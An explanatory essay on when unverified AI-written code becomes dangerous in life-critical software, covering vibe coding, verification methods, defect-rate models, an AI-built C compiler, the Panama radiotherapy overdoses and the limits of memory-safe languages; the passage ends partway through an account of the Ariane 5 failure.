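# When unverified AI-written code becomes unsafe in life-critical software

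## What is delegated to the AI, and what counts as checking its work

Life-critical software is software whose failure can directly cause death or serious injury. Examples include the software that runs drug infusion pumps, airliner flight controls, car brakes and airbags, and railway signals. Makers have long had to produce evidence that this software works before anyone's life depends on it, and much of that evidence has come from people reading the code. AI systems can now write whole programs from a description in ordinary language, and some users run these programs without looking at the code.

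The use makes a program life-critical. A routine that multiplies two numbers is harmless in a game, and it becomes life-critical once a hospital works out doses with it. Most life-critical software is embedded, meaning that it sits inside a device and controls hardware, and Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, name cars, health care and aerospace as fields where its failure can be a safety hazard. But the firmware in a doorbell is embedded too and threatens nobody, while a dosing spreadsheet on an ordinary laptop is not embedded and could kill. Surveys of "embedded" developers therefore cover a good deal of software that cannot hurt anyone. (Safety standards deal with the difference by grading software according to the worst harm its failure can do.)

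### From an instruction to a program

The first AI coding assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. According to eu-LISA, the European Union's agency for large-scale IT systems, they have since developed into agents, which carry out long sequences of actions from a task given in plain language. An agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text and code that produces text piece by piece. Ordinary software lets the model open files, change them and run other programs.

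After someone types an instruction, the agent collects existing code that seems relevant and the model writes new code. The agent then runs the compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can execute, and often runs some tests as well. It sends any error messages back to the model, which revises the code, and this repeats until there are no more errors or the agent stops trying. An engineer at an electronics company told Sun and Staron that access to the compiler alone makes a model much better. Sun and Staron also point out that a model's output can vary between runs and between model versions, so the same instruction may yield a different program next month, and evidence about the first program doesn't carry over to the second.

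How much a person delegates to the AI depends on how much they specify. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO built for automotive code. For each function (a named unit of a program), the model receives the function's inputs, its documentation, the full text of the requirements it must satisfy, a diagram of the intended behaviour if one exists, and descriptions of the other functions it may call. One function, for example, must check that engine speed is between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. People have already decided what the function is for and how it connects to the rest of the program. The model determines how the function performs the check and what it does when engine data are missing.

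Someone who asks a model to "write me a program that controls this pump" also delegates the design and most of the requirements, and may never learn which requirements the model assumed.

### Vibe coding

In a post on X in February 2025, the programmer and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named the loosest way of working with AI "vibe coding" and described it as forgetting "that the code even exists". *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, reproduces the post in full. Karpathy accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. When a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. The code grew past what he could easily follow. He said only that this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

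In a March 2025 reply that Willison (2025) logged, Karpathy wrote that he himself rarely worked entirely this way, and that he more often still looked at the code and added complexity slowly.

The term soon spread to any programming with AI, and several programmers objected. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, reserves it for building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes. He considers it ordinary software development if a programmer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else, even if an LLM wrote it. *Vibe Coding* makes the same distinction and uses "agentic programming" for letting a model write all the code while a programmer reviews it and attends to its structure. The objectors are right in a way that matters for safety, because we can infer little about the danger of code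 from its AI authorship until we also know what checking followed.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that software meets its stated requirements, from validation, which is checking that those requirements are right for the software's real use.

Suppose the maker of an infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate, writes down one requirement: the pump must never deliver more than 10 millilitres an hour (an invented figure). Verifying the program means establishing that it keeps to this limit in all circumstances. The code might break the limit if, for example, it checks the rate a nurse types in but not the stored rate the pump uses when it restarts after a power cut.

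Validating the requirement means establishing that 10 millilitres an hour is a safe limit. If the designers assumed a solution with 1 milligram of drug per millilitre, the limit caps the dose at 10 milligrams an hour. If a hospital fills the pump with a solution ten times as strong, a patient can receive 100 milligrams an hour while the program still meets its requirement. Comparing the code with the requirement would not reveal this fault, because the fault is in the requirement.

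### Unread code and unverified code

Unread code is code that no person has read. Unverified code is code that someone puts to use without evidence, independent of its author, that it meets its requirements. People often treat these as the same, and vibe coding usually produces code that is both, but code can have either property without the other.

Suppose an agent writes the pump's rate control and nobody reads the code, but a separate team tests it hard against the 10-millilitre limit, or a proof checker confirms that no sequence of inputs can exceed it. There is then real evidence that the code keeps to the limit. If instead a tired engineer skims the two thousand lines, sees nothing odd and signs the form, there is hardly any evidence that the limit holds.

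If the danger is that code goes unverified, rather than unread, people might not have to read all of it as fast as agents write it. Other methods might be enough, depending on how much each can establish. Vibe coders check a program by trying it out, but this is a weak check because the person who requested the program is its only tester and notices only the problems that happen to appear.

Independence is the hard part of the definition. A checker is independent if it does not share the author's assumptions, errors or incentives. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that the model that wrote a piece of code is poorly placed to judge whether that code needs scrutiny, so their assistant has a separate "verify" tool that developers can run at any time on any code. In a two-week pilot on active production projects, nine AUMOVIO developers reported using it more than the tools for generating and editing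 code, and they ran it on their own code too. This evidence is limited because the group was small and the usage was self-reported. The tool is also only partly independent, because the developer decides when to check but the tool applies the same rules the model receives when it writes code.

### Four ways to check

In code review, another programmer reads the source code to check whether it meets the requirements. A good reviewer can also notice cases the requirements leave out, such as a restart after a power cut. How much a review catches depends on how carefully the reviewer reads and how well they understand the program.

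Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the correct output. Engineers call whatever determines the correct output the test oracle. Tests at 9, 10 and 11 millilitres an hour show only how the pump behaved at those settings on that occasion, and any claim about other settings or occasions is an inference.

In automatic analysis, a tool searches the code, usually without running it, for patterns known to cause faults, such as using a memory address before checking that it is valid. The tool can cover the whole program quickly, but it can find only the kinds of fault its makers built it to detect.

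Proof starts with a formal specification, which states the requirement mathematically, for example that the commanded rate is at most 10 for every possible sequence of key presses, sensor readings and power cuts. A machine then checks a proof that the code satisfies the specification. A valid proof covers every case the specification describes, including those no tester would think of, but it cannot show that 10 was the right limit.

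It is easy to read more into a check's result than the check tested. Zinovyeva and colleagues scored code with simple pattern matchers, which by design left out any rule that requires following data through the program or understanding what the code means. The generated C code scored better than the code AUMOVIO's own engineers had shipped. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to the kind of code the checkers score highly, and don't claim that the model writes better C than the engineers. They say that production use needs established analysis tools.

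### How far generated code has reached

It is hard to establish how much AI-generated code has reached products that can hurt people, partly because most of the figures come from companies with something to sell. The most striking figures are in a 2025 report by RunSafe Security, which surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Of these, 80.5% said they use AI tools in development, and 83.5% said they had deployed AI-generated code to production systems. RunSafe says such code already runs in systems including medical devices, industrial controls, vehicles and energy infrastructure.

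RunSafe sells protection for embedded software, and its report also found that most respondents rate such protection as highly important, so the numbers should be treated with care but not discarded. The meaning of "deployed" matters more. According to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, the term covered both broad use and limited cases, and nearly half of respondents used generated code across multiple systems. One generated routine in a pump's display menu would presumably count the same as a generated dosing controller. Testing and validation was the leading use of AI, named by 28% of respondents, while 19% named code generation. The teams also described a mixture of testing, static analysis, manual review, run-time monitoring and outside audits, so "deployed" does not mean "unverified".

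Other surveys of the same trades also found that AI tools are common. Black Duck, which also sells software-security products, surveyed over 750 developers for its 2025 report on embedded software and found that 89% of development teams use AI coding assistants. A quarter of the organizations forbid them, and three quarters of those admit that their developers use them anyway, so AI may be writing code despite a ban in nearly one organization in five. In a survey of 450 automotive professionals by the tool vendor Perforce (2026), 71% said they use AI in product design, but that covers far more than generated code.

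*AI Copilots & Code Generation for the IoT*, by the market research firm VDC Research, draws on a survey of 600 engineers. It reports that demand for code generation has been slower to grow in embedded engineering organizations than in ordinary business IT. VDC expects near-term adoption to be strongest where safety is not at stake, as in consumer electronics and smart-home devices. VDC and RunSafe could both be right, because a company that has shipped a single generated routine counts toward RunSafe's 83.5% even if it has been slow to adopt code generation more widely.

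No independent survey seems to have measured how much generated code is in life-critical functions, or how much of it was added without verification. University research does not provide a percentage either. In one study, Sun and Staron interviewed ten senior experts, chosen because they were already working with generative AI, at four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. These experts wanted engineers to stay in control of the method, and one said that a developer "cannot just take the code" and has to rewrite it.

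In software generally, developers use AI less as the stakes rise. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports a survey by Sonar, a code-review company, in which 88% of developers used AI for prototypes, 73% for customer-facing applications and 58% for internal software that a business depends on. In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), an academic survey, 53% of 131 respondents would not be comfortable deploying generated code without human review, and another 21% would consider it only for non-critical tasks. Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (2026) describes a survey by the vendor Flux in which nearly half of engineering organizations run generated code in production. Makers of medical devices and power-grid controllers seem unlikely to be well ahead of everyone else, so RunSafe's 83.5% is probably best read as the share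 of embedded teams that have let at least some generated code through somewhere.

AI writes a growing share of the code that developers commit, meaning the code they enter into a project's shared record. Sonar's earlier survey put that share at up to 42%, and Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* puts it at 65%.

Willison advises beginners to limit vibe coding to low-stakes projects and to ask whether bugs in the code could harm anyone. The answer is clear for a weekend game or a drug pump. It is less clear for a script that a ward technician writes to tidy up a dosing table, or for a generated routine that sits deep inside a brake controller and supports a dozen other components. When does skipping verification become unsafe, and what determines that?

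## How danger grows with a program's size and use, from scripts to controllers

A longer program has more room for mistakes, so a million unchecked lines seem more dangerous than fifty. A simple model of defects shows how far this is true and why nobody can name a number of lines below which skipping verification is safe.

### A model of size

A residual defect is a fault that remains in a program when it goes into use. Most are a nuisance at worst, but some can lead to death or injury. If a program has *L* lines and an average of *d* residual defects per line, and a fraction *f* of those defects is dangerous, then it contains *d*·*f*·*L* dangerous defects on average.

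What matters to a patient is whether it contains any. If each line independently has a chance d·f of containing a dangerous defect, then it is free of one with chance 1 − d·f, and all the lines are free with chance (1 − d·f) multiplied by itself L times. When d·f is small, that product is almost exactly exp(−d·f·L), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one dangerous defect is therefore:

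1 − exp(−d·f·L)

Suppose code has one residual defect per 1,000 lines, and one defect in 1,000 is dangerous (both values are invented for illustration). The code then has one dangerous defect per million lines. A program of 100,000 lines has 0.1 dangerous defects on average, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other program sizes and for code with ten times as many defects.

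| Lines of code | Chance of a dangerous defect at 1 defect per 1,000 lines | Chance at 10 defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

If we tolerate a chance *p* of a dangerous defect, the same formula gives a maximum program length of L = −ln(1 − p) / (d·f), where ln is the natural logarithm. With one dangerous defect per million lines, a tolerance of 1% allows about 10,000 lines, and a tolerance of one in a million allows one line.

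A maker might reasonably want the chance of a dangerous defect to be as low as one in a million, because all copies of a program share its defects. If a maker ships 10,000 pumps with the same software, a 1% chance of a dangerous defect means a 99% chance that none of the pumps has it and a 1% chance that all of them do, rather than about 100 defective pumps.

So no line count is safe in general. The limit depends on the risk we tolerate and on d and f, which differ from program to program. Suppose a dose calculator has only 100 lines, nearly all of them arithmetic, and half of its possible defects would change the dose dangerously. At one defect per 1,000 lines, it has a 4.9% chance of containing a dangerous one. A 50,000-line program with the same defect rate has the same chance if one in 1,000 of its defects is dangerous.

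In this model, finding and repairing defects lowers d. Designing the device so that most failures are harmless, for example by making a pump stop and sound an alarm, lowers f. If either falls tenfold, the program can have ten times as many lines at the same risk. Someone who uses unverified code accepts whatever d the AI left in it, usually without estimating it.

### How many defects generated code contains

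Good measurements of d for generated code are hard to find. Researchers mostly count alerts from automatic analysis tools, which miss some defects and raise false alarms, so the counts are only a rough guide to d.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic of the recent studies, examines code in actual projects. Mao, Zhao and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for comments crediting an AI tool. From the files they found, they extracted 42,792 functions and similar units that an AI had probably written. They inspected 100 functions by hand and judged that the AI credit was correct for 87. For each unit, they then looked for up to two pieces of human code of similar length, in the same project and language, from before the project's first known use of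 AI.

Across more than 50 measures, Mao and colleagues found only small differences between the generated and the human code, much smaller than earlier laboratory studies had reported. The security comparison varied by programming language.

The small differences are encouraging for AI-assisted programming, but we can infer less from them about unverified code. Mao and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because developers use AI carefully in real projects. Somebody decided to keep each of these functions, and presumably rejected or repaired others. A vibe coder skips that step, so the code they run could have quite a bit higher defect density.

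Earlier work gives some reason to think so. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The generated code was simpler and more repetitive and had fewer problems that make a program hard to maintain, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the GitHub result, since the code and the models were different, and models have improved since.

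The largest comparison is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which covers almost 800,000 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C, with one function in each pair written by AI and the other by a human. Each pair starts from the same short description and list of inputs, so any difference in quality comes from who wrote the function, not from the task. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones and had about half as many branches (points where the program chooses between actions). The study advises reviewers of generated code to worry less about excessive complexity and to look for missing checks on input, unused parameters, leftover debugging code and insecure default settings.

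I don't think the model supports the conclusion that a program half as long is half as dangerous here. Halving L halves the expected number of defects, but leaving out a needed check also makes a program shorter.

A function might set a pump's rate without first checking that the value someone typed is a sensible number. It would be shorter than a function with the check, and an analysis tool may not flag it. If the half missing from the generated functions included such checks, then L went down and f went up.

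Human programmers don't set a very high standard either. In 2004 William Guttman, director of a consortium for more dependable software, said that commercial and corporate programs could have as many as 20 to 30 bugs per 1,000 lines. McCormick (2004) reports the remark in *Can Software Kill?* without supporting measurements, and "bugs" can include a misspelt menu. Still, if a program has 20 defects per 1,000 lines and one defect in 1,000 is dangerous, a program of 100,000 lines has an 86% chance of at least one dangerous defect. The program size at which the risk reaches 1% drops from 10,000 lines to about 500.

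The plausible values of d therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, and the limit changes by the same factor. The value of f is even less certain, because it depends on the program's surroundings as well as its code. In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) distinguish a hazard, which is a flaw in the code, from a risk, which exists only if something can trigger the flaw. Their example is a web server with vulnerable code that an attacker's data cannot reach. If a later network change lets that data through, the hazard becomes a risk even though the code is unchanged.

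### Clusters and interactions

The formula also treats defects as independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose that dangerous defects come in groups of five, because the AI made the same unit error in five functions. If programs still have 0.1 dangerous defects on average, only about 2% of programs contain any, compared with 9.5% under the formula, but each affected program contains five. Generated code may be especially prone to repeated defects, since *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* found that it follows templates and resembles other AI code more than it resembles human code.

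The first unknown on Aitel and Geer's list is whether bugs are sparse or dense. Finding one bug is real progress in a program that has six, but it makes little difference in a program that has 6,000. A vibe coder who has just fixed a bug can't tell from the fix which kind of program they have.

As a program grows, interactions between its parts can make it more dangerous. An interaction defect appears only when two parts run together, though each works properly alone. In a pump, one routine might silence the alarm for two minutes while a nurse changes the bag, and another might freeze all timers while the pump runs on its battery. If a nurse changes the bag during a power cut, the two-minute timer freezes and the alarm stays silent until the power returns.

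Ten parts can form 45 pairs and 100 parts can form 4,950, so ten times as many parts make 110 times as many pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, and good design keeps it that way. But where pairs do affect each other, the expected number of defects grows faster than L, and the simple formula underestimates the risk in large programs. It also underestimates the risk in a short routine deep inside a brake controller if a dozen other components rely on it. Reading that routine line by line might not help because, as Aitel and Geer note, a bug may not be in any single line. They cite Spectre, a security flaw researchers disclosed in 2018 that let attackers extract secrets by exploiting software and hardware that each seemed to work correctly.

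### A generated program of 100,000 lines

In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Claude's developer Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how AI agents wrote a large program almost unaided. He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch, without internet access. Each agent repeatedly claimed a task, wrote code for it and merged the result with the other agents' work. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the agents' working environment.

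The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. It can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as widely used programs such as SQLite and PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created several major compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

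Near the end of the project, as the compiler grew, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests that ran on every change. But when he tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke working features. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

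Some of those limitations remained. An early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it relies on GCC, the long-established free C compiler, for that stage. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still somewhat buggy. The compiler builds many projects but not all, and Carlini does not consider it a replacement for a real compiler.

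Carlini also ran into faults caused by interactions between files. Linux consists of many files, and when the whole system failed to run, all 16 agents worked on the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler compile only a random selection. If Linux then ran, the fault was not in that selection, and if it failed, the agents could narrow the selection down. Even after this had worked, the agents had to search for pairs of files that failed together but worked separately, because testing one file at a time would have missed those faults.

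This fits the idea that defects grow faster than length, but it is only one project, and Carlini doesn't report how many breakages there were at each size. Large projects written by people have the same problem. The size at which things start to break also depends on the model. Carlini had tried the task on earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Later models will presumably get further than Opus 4.6 did.

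The agents also had a test oracle, which most projects lack. They could use GCC as often as they liked to see what a correctly compiled Linux should do. The maker of a new drug pump usually has no finished pump of the same design to compare it with. Carlini says the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

Whether a 99% pass rate is good enough also depends on how the software is used. In a suite of 1,000 tests, it leaves ten failures. A hobbyist can live with that, but a compiler's faults can end up in any program it translates, and some of those programs might control brakes. Carlini, who used to test the security of companies' products by breaking into them, wrote that the project left him uneasy. He warns that people can easily see the tests pass and assume the job is done, and he worries about programmers deploying software they have never personally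 verified.

### What size leaves out

The size model estimates how likely a program is to contain a dangerous defect. It doesn't estimate how often the defect will do harm, how many people it can reach, whether anyone will notice, or whether they can undo the damage. These factors would make a defect in a program that controls a drug pump more dangerous than one in a script that renames holiday photographs, even if both programs were 200 lines long and equally likely to contain a defect.

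The more hours a program runs, the more often a defect in it is likely to appear. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the defect appears on average once in a million hours of running. If the script runs for one minute a week, its owner would have to wait more than a million years to see the fault. If a maker sells 10,000 pumps and each runs for 12 hours a day, together they run for nearly 44 million hours a year, and the fault appears about 44 times a year. The code is no worse in the pumps, but it runs for so many more hours that rare conditions that never arise on one laptop arise regularly across thousands of hospital beds.

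The script puts one person at risk, or perhaps a family. The pumps may treat hundreds of thousands of patients, none of whom chose the software or can inspect it. Willison gives more weight to possible harm if other people will use a program, and he advises beginners to have someone more experienced look at a vibe-coded program before they share it. Other users are also likely to do things with the program that its author never tried.

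Errors in a controller can also be harder to notice than errors in a script. The owner of the photographs sees the wrong names as soon as he opens the folder, but if a pump delivers 14 millilitres an hour while its screen shows 10, the nurse sees the number she expects. The patient may get worse, but doctors may well blame the disease, because patients who need drug pumps are often very ill already.

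Finally, the owner of the photographs can restore a copy, correct the script and run it again, whereas nobody can take a drug back out of a patient's bloodstream. Some drugs have an antidote, but it helps only if somebody notices the error in time.

These differences don't always favour scripts. A careless renaming script can give two photographs the same name, so that one overwrites the other without warning, and the loss is permanent if there is no copy. Willison mentions people who vibe coded a feature that used a paid online service, set no spending limit and ran up bills of thousands of dollars. Nobody died in these cases because the programs were used for tasks on which no life depended, and that would still be true if the programs were ten times longer.

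The ward technician's script for tidying up a dosing table may be only 40 lines long, but it needs the same checking as the pump controller because it resembles the controller in every other respect considered here. Nurses who didn't write the script use the table on every shift. A wrong dose in the table looks just like a right one, and nurses can't take back a dose they have given.

### Why scripts have such a good record

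People who vibe code small tools often report that the tools work, and there is no reason to doubt them. Willison alone has published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments. The author of a small script usually knows what the result should look like, checks it right away, and can try again if it is wrong, so the author acts as the test oracle on every run. Even if the generated code has many errors, the method works because they are easy to see and do little harm.

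The record of successful scripts doesn't show that code from the same AI would do equally well in a more serious job. It is a biased sample, because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 scripts and 200 of them contain a mistake. Of those, 180 crash or produce obvious nonsense, and their users have the AI fix them. The other 20 produce plausible wrong answers, and their users never find out. Users will report that all 1,000 scripts worked in the end, although 2% of them are wrong.

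Suppose the same AI writes pump software with the same mixture of mistakes. Engineers would notice the obvious mistakes the first time they switched the pump on, but the silent ones would reach patients, and nobody can tell from the scripts' record how common those are.

People can miss a mistake even when they have reason to look for one. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) describes an exercise that Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, gave his class. The students had to fix a security flaw in an AI agent, and a coding assistant proposed a two-phase confirmation procedure that sounded robust but didn't work at all. About 80% of the students lost marks because they trusted the assistant. This was only one class, but the students were studying software engineering, and without a professor to mark their work they might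 have assumed the fix had worked.

Kästner says that much of the extra code AI produces is one-off scripts and internal dashboards that nobody would have bothered to write before. He doesn't object to such disposable software and makes it for his own teaching, but he worries that people will bring the same casual attitude to systems where quality and security matter.

### Panama, 2000–2001

A modest program, written by people long before AI coding assistants, shows how deadly a silent error can be. The National Oncology Institute in Panama City treated cancer patients with radiation from a cobalt machine. A separate program, from the American company Multidata Systems International, calculated how long each treatment should last. The hospital's physicists copied the result onto the patient's chart, and the program did not control the machine.

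Multidata had fewer than 15 employees and about $2 million in annual sales when McCormick wrote about it in 2004, so the program was presumably small compared with the software in an airliner or a modern car.

To protect healthy tissue, doctors place metal blocks in the beam, and the physicists had to trace the outline of each block into the program. The program accepted at most four blocks per beam. One doctor wanted five, and in August 2000 the physicists found a way around the limit by entering several blocks together as if they were one. They traced the inner edges of the blocks as one loop, then the outer edges as another.

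The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of doctors and physicists to investigate the accident. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes how the team reproduced the error. The program calculated a treatment time about twice as long as it should have been when they traced both loops in the same direction, but an essentially correct time when they traced the loops in opposite directions. It drew the same diagram of the blocks either way and gave no warning. The number of blocks did not matter, because even one small block in the corner of the beam produced the error when entered as a double loop.

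The hospital used the new method for 28 patients. By the time the IAEA team arrived in May 2001, eight of them had died, at least five probably from the radiation. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) reports that 23 of the 28 had died by September 2005, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation. Borrás, a medical physicist who took part in the investigation, reports doses 10% to 105% higher than prescribed.

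The error lasted about seven months, even though the hospital had checks. A second physicist checked that the numbers on each chart matched the program's output, but nobody recalculated the treatment time by hand. In February 2001, during the overdoses, outside auditors tested the program. They used it to calculate treatments, irradiated a tank of water, and found that the measured and calculated doses agreed to within 2.1%. But they tested only beams with one block or none, because nobody had told them about the new way of entering several. The audit therefore didn't cover the treatments that were giving patients fatal overdoses.

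By November 2000, doctors had noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong because they assumed the program's calculations were correct. Patients with pelvic cancers often have such symptoms after normal radiotherapy, and the overdosed patients were a small minority of those the hospital treated. In March 2001, one of the physicists, Olivia Saldaña, discovered the error when she noticed that two patients with similar treatment areas had very different treatment times.

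People argued for a long time about who was at fault. Multidata's general business manager told McCormick that the program had calculated the correct dose for the data it received, and the manual did make users responsible for verifying the results. A Panamanian court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison, and they appealed. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, listed three contributing factors: the hospital did not verify its treatment plans, the physicists entered the blocks in an unusual way, and the software misinterpreted what they had entered. Its inspectors also found that Multidata had known of the fault since at least September 1992 and had received at least six complaints about such calculation errors.

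Multidata's defence depends on the idea that software isn't defective if it fails only when people use it in ways its maker didn't intend. That argument may work in court, but it doesn't protect patients, because people will use a program in unintended ways if it lets them. This program accepted the data and displayed a diagram that looked right.

The hospital installed the program in 1993 and never had it maintained. It had been in use for seven years when the physicists changed how they entered the blocks.

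## Why memory-safe code can still cause deaths

The planning program in Panama took valid coordinates and calculated the wrong treatment time. Investigators did not report a memory error. Compilers for some languages now reject many memory errors automatically, so generated code that compiles can look as if it has already been checked, even if it makes this kind of mistake.

### What a memory-safe language prevents

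Memory safety guarantees that a program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. Suppose a pump stores its last eight alarms in a row of eight memory slots, and the next slot holds the drug rate. If a routine writes a ninth alarm, it overwrites the rate. This is called a buffer overflow, and C does nothing to prevent it. A memory-safe language checks each position against the length of the row. In Rust, a memory-safe language for low-level software, the ninth write would make the program "panic", which normally stops it with an error message.

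In a use-after-free error, a program frees a piece of memory, the computer reuses it for something else, and another part of the program keeps using the old address. The pump's dosing routine might then read a number that belongs to the alarm log. Most memory-safe languages prevent this with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory only when no part of the program can still reach it. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) explains that operating systems and other low-level software often can't use one.

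Rust relies instead on rules that its compiler enforces before the program runs. Each value has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but the compiler rejects the program if a borrow could outlast it. At any moment, either several borrowers can read the value or a single one can change it. Rust applies similar rules to threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, to prevent data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location at once, without a lock, and at least one of them writes to it.

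These guarantees cover what programmers call safe Rust. A programmer can mark a block of code as "unsafe", for example to call a library written in C. Inside that block, the compiler permits some memory operations that it can't check, so the programmer has to make sure they are valid.

### The case for relying on it

In 2019, Microsoft reported that about 70% of the security vulnerabilities it fixed and registered each year were memory errors. That share had hardly changed in over a decade, despite code review, training and automatic analysis. Chromium's *Memory safety* gives about the same share for 912 serious security bugs in Google's Chrome browser since 2015, a finding that Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) dates to 2020.

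Changing programming languages can greatly reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities. In Google's Android phone system, they fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, as Google wrote more of its new code in Rust (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. The Rust flaw was in unsafe code in an image-handling library, and Google fixed it before release. An estimate based on one flaw is shaky, and people have had longer to search the older code. But even if the true Rust rate were ten times higher, it would still be 1/500 of the C and C++ rate.

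In its coverage of the RunSafe survey, Help Net Security reports that memory flaws account for most vulnerabilities in embedded software, that C and C++ remain common there, and that AI systems trained on such code will probably repeat its patterns. This is a good reason to ask an AI for Rust if nobody is going to read the code.

Rust may also reduce mistakes other than memory errors. Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes to Android about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. The same engineers often write both, which makes the comparison fairer, though the two languages may be used for different jobs. A change is rolled back only if someone notices a problem, so this measure would miss errors whose results looked correct.

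### What the 70% counts

The 70% figure from Microsoft and Google is the share of security vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit, that were memory errors. It isn't a share of dangerous failures. Suppose a pump program written in C has ten security flaws, seven of them memory errors, and another ten faults that give a wrong dose with no attacker involved (these numbers are invented). If rewriting it in safe Rust removed all seven memory errors and changed nothing else, 70% of the security flaws would be gone, but all ten dosing faults would remain.

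Here is one such fault in safe Rust. The function takes the dose a doctor has ordered and the strength of the drug solution, and calculates how fast the pump should run:

```rust
fn rate_ml_per_hour(dose_mg_per_hour: f64, strength_percent: f64) -> f64 {
    // a 1% solution has 1 mg of drug in each ml
    let mg_per_ml = strength_percent;
    dose_mg_per_hour / mg_per_ml
}
```

The comment is wrong. A 1% solution has 1 gram of drug in 100 millilitres, or 10 milligrams per millilitre. If a doctor orders 5 milligrams an hour, the pump should run at 0.5 millilitres an hour. This function returns 5, so the patient gets 50 milligrams an hour, ten times the ordered dose. A check against the earlier example's limit of 10 millilitres an hour would not catch the error, because the rate is well below it.

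The compiler accepts the function because it uses memory safely. If the programmer defines "percent" and "milligrams per millilitre" as separate types, the Rust compiler will also reject code that confuses them. But someone still has to write the conversion between the two, and the compiler will accept one that multiplies by 1 instead of 10.

Safe Rust allows many other faults that could hurt a patient on a drug pump:

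| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula | The program multiplies the dose by the patient's weight twice. |
| Missed deadline | The check for air in the tube should take a tenth of a second, but takes two seconds while the screen redraws. |
| Deadlock | The motor routine has locked the rate and is waiting for the log, while the logging routine has locked the log and is waiting for the rate. Neither runs again, and the motor keeps its last speed. |
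| Logical race | A nurse lowers the rate from 8 to 2 just after the program has read the 8, and the motor starts at 8. |
| Wrong requirement | The pump keeps to a limit that the designers worked out for a weaker solution. |
| Stop at an unsafe moment | The program panics while the pump is delivering a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure. |

The logical race is easy to confuse with a data race. Even if both routines lock the rate properly whenever they use it, which prevents a data race, the motor can still start with an out-of-date number. Rust's rules control access to memory, but they don't determine which of two permitted events should happen first. Faults in the order of events contributed to the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in the 1980s.

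### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, an uncrewed rocket, veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after launch. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number too big for the space the software had reserved for it.

Ariane 5 had two identical units, one active and one on standby, that measured the rocket's angle and movement and sent the results to the main computer. Their software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4 and included a routine for aligning the sensors before launch. Although the routine served no purpose after lift-off, on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that a countdown could resume quickly after a late interruption. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

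The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so one of the values the alignment routine calculated grew much larger than anyone had expected.
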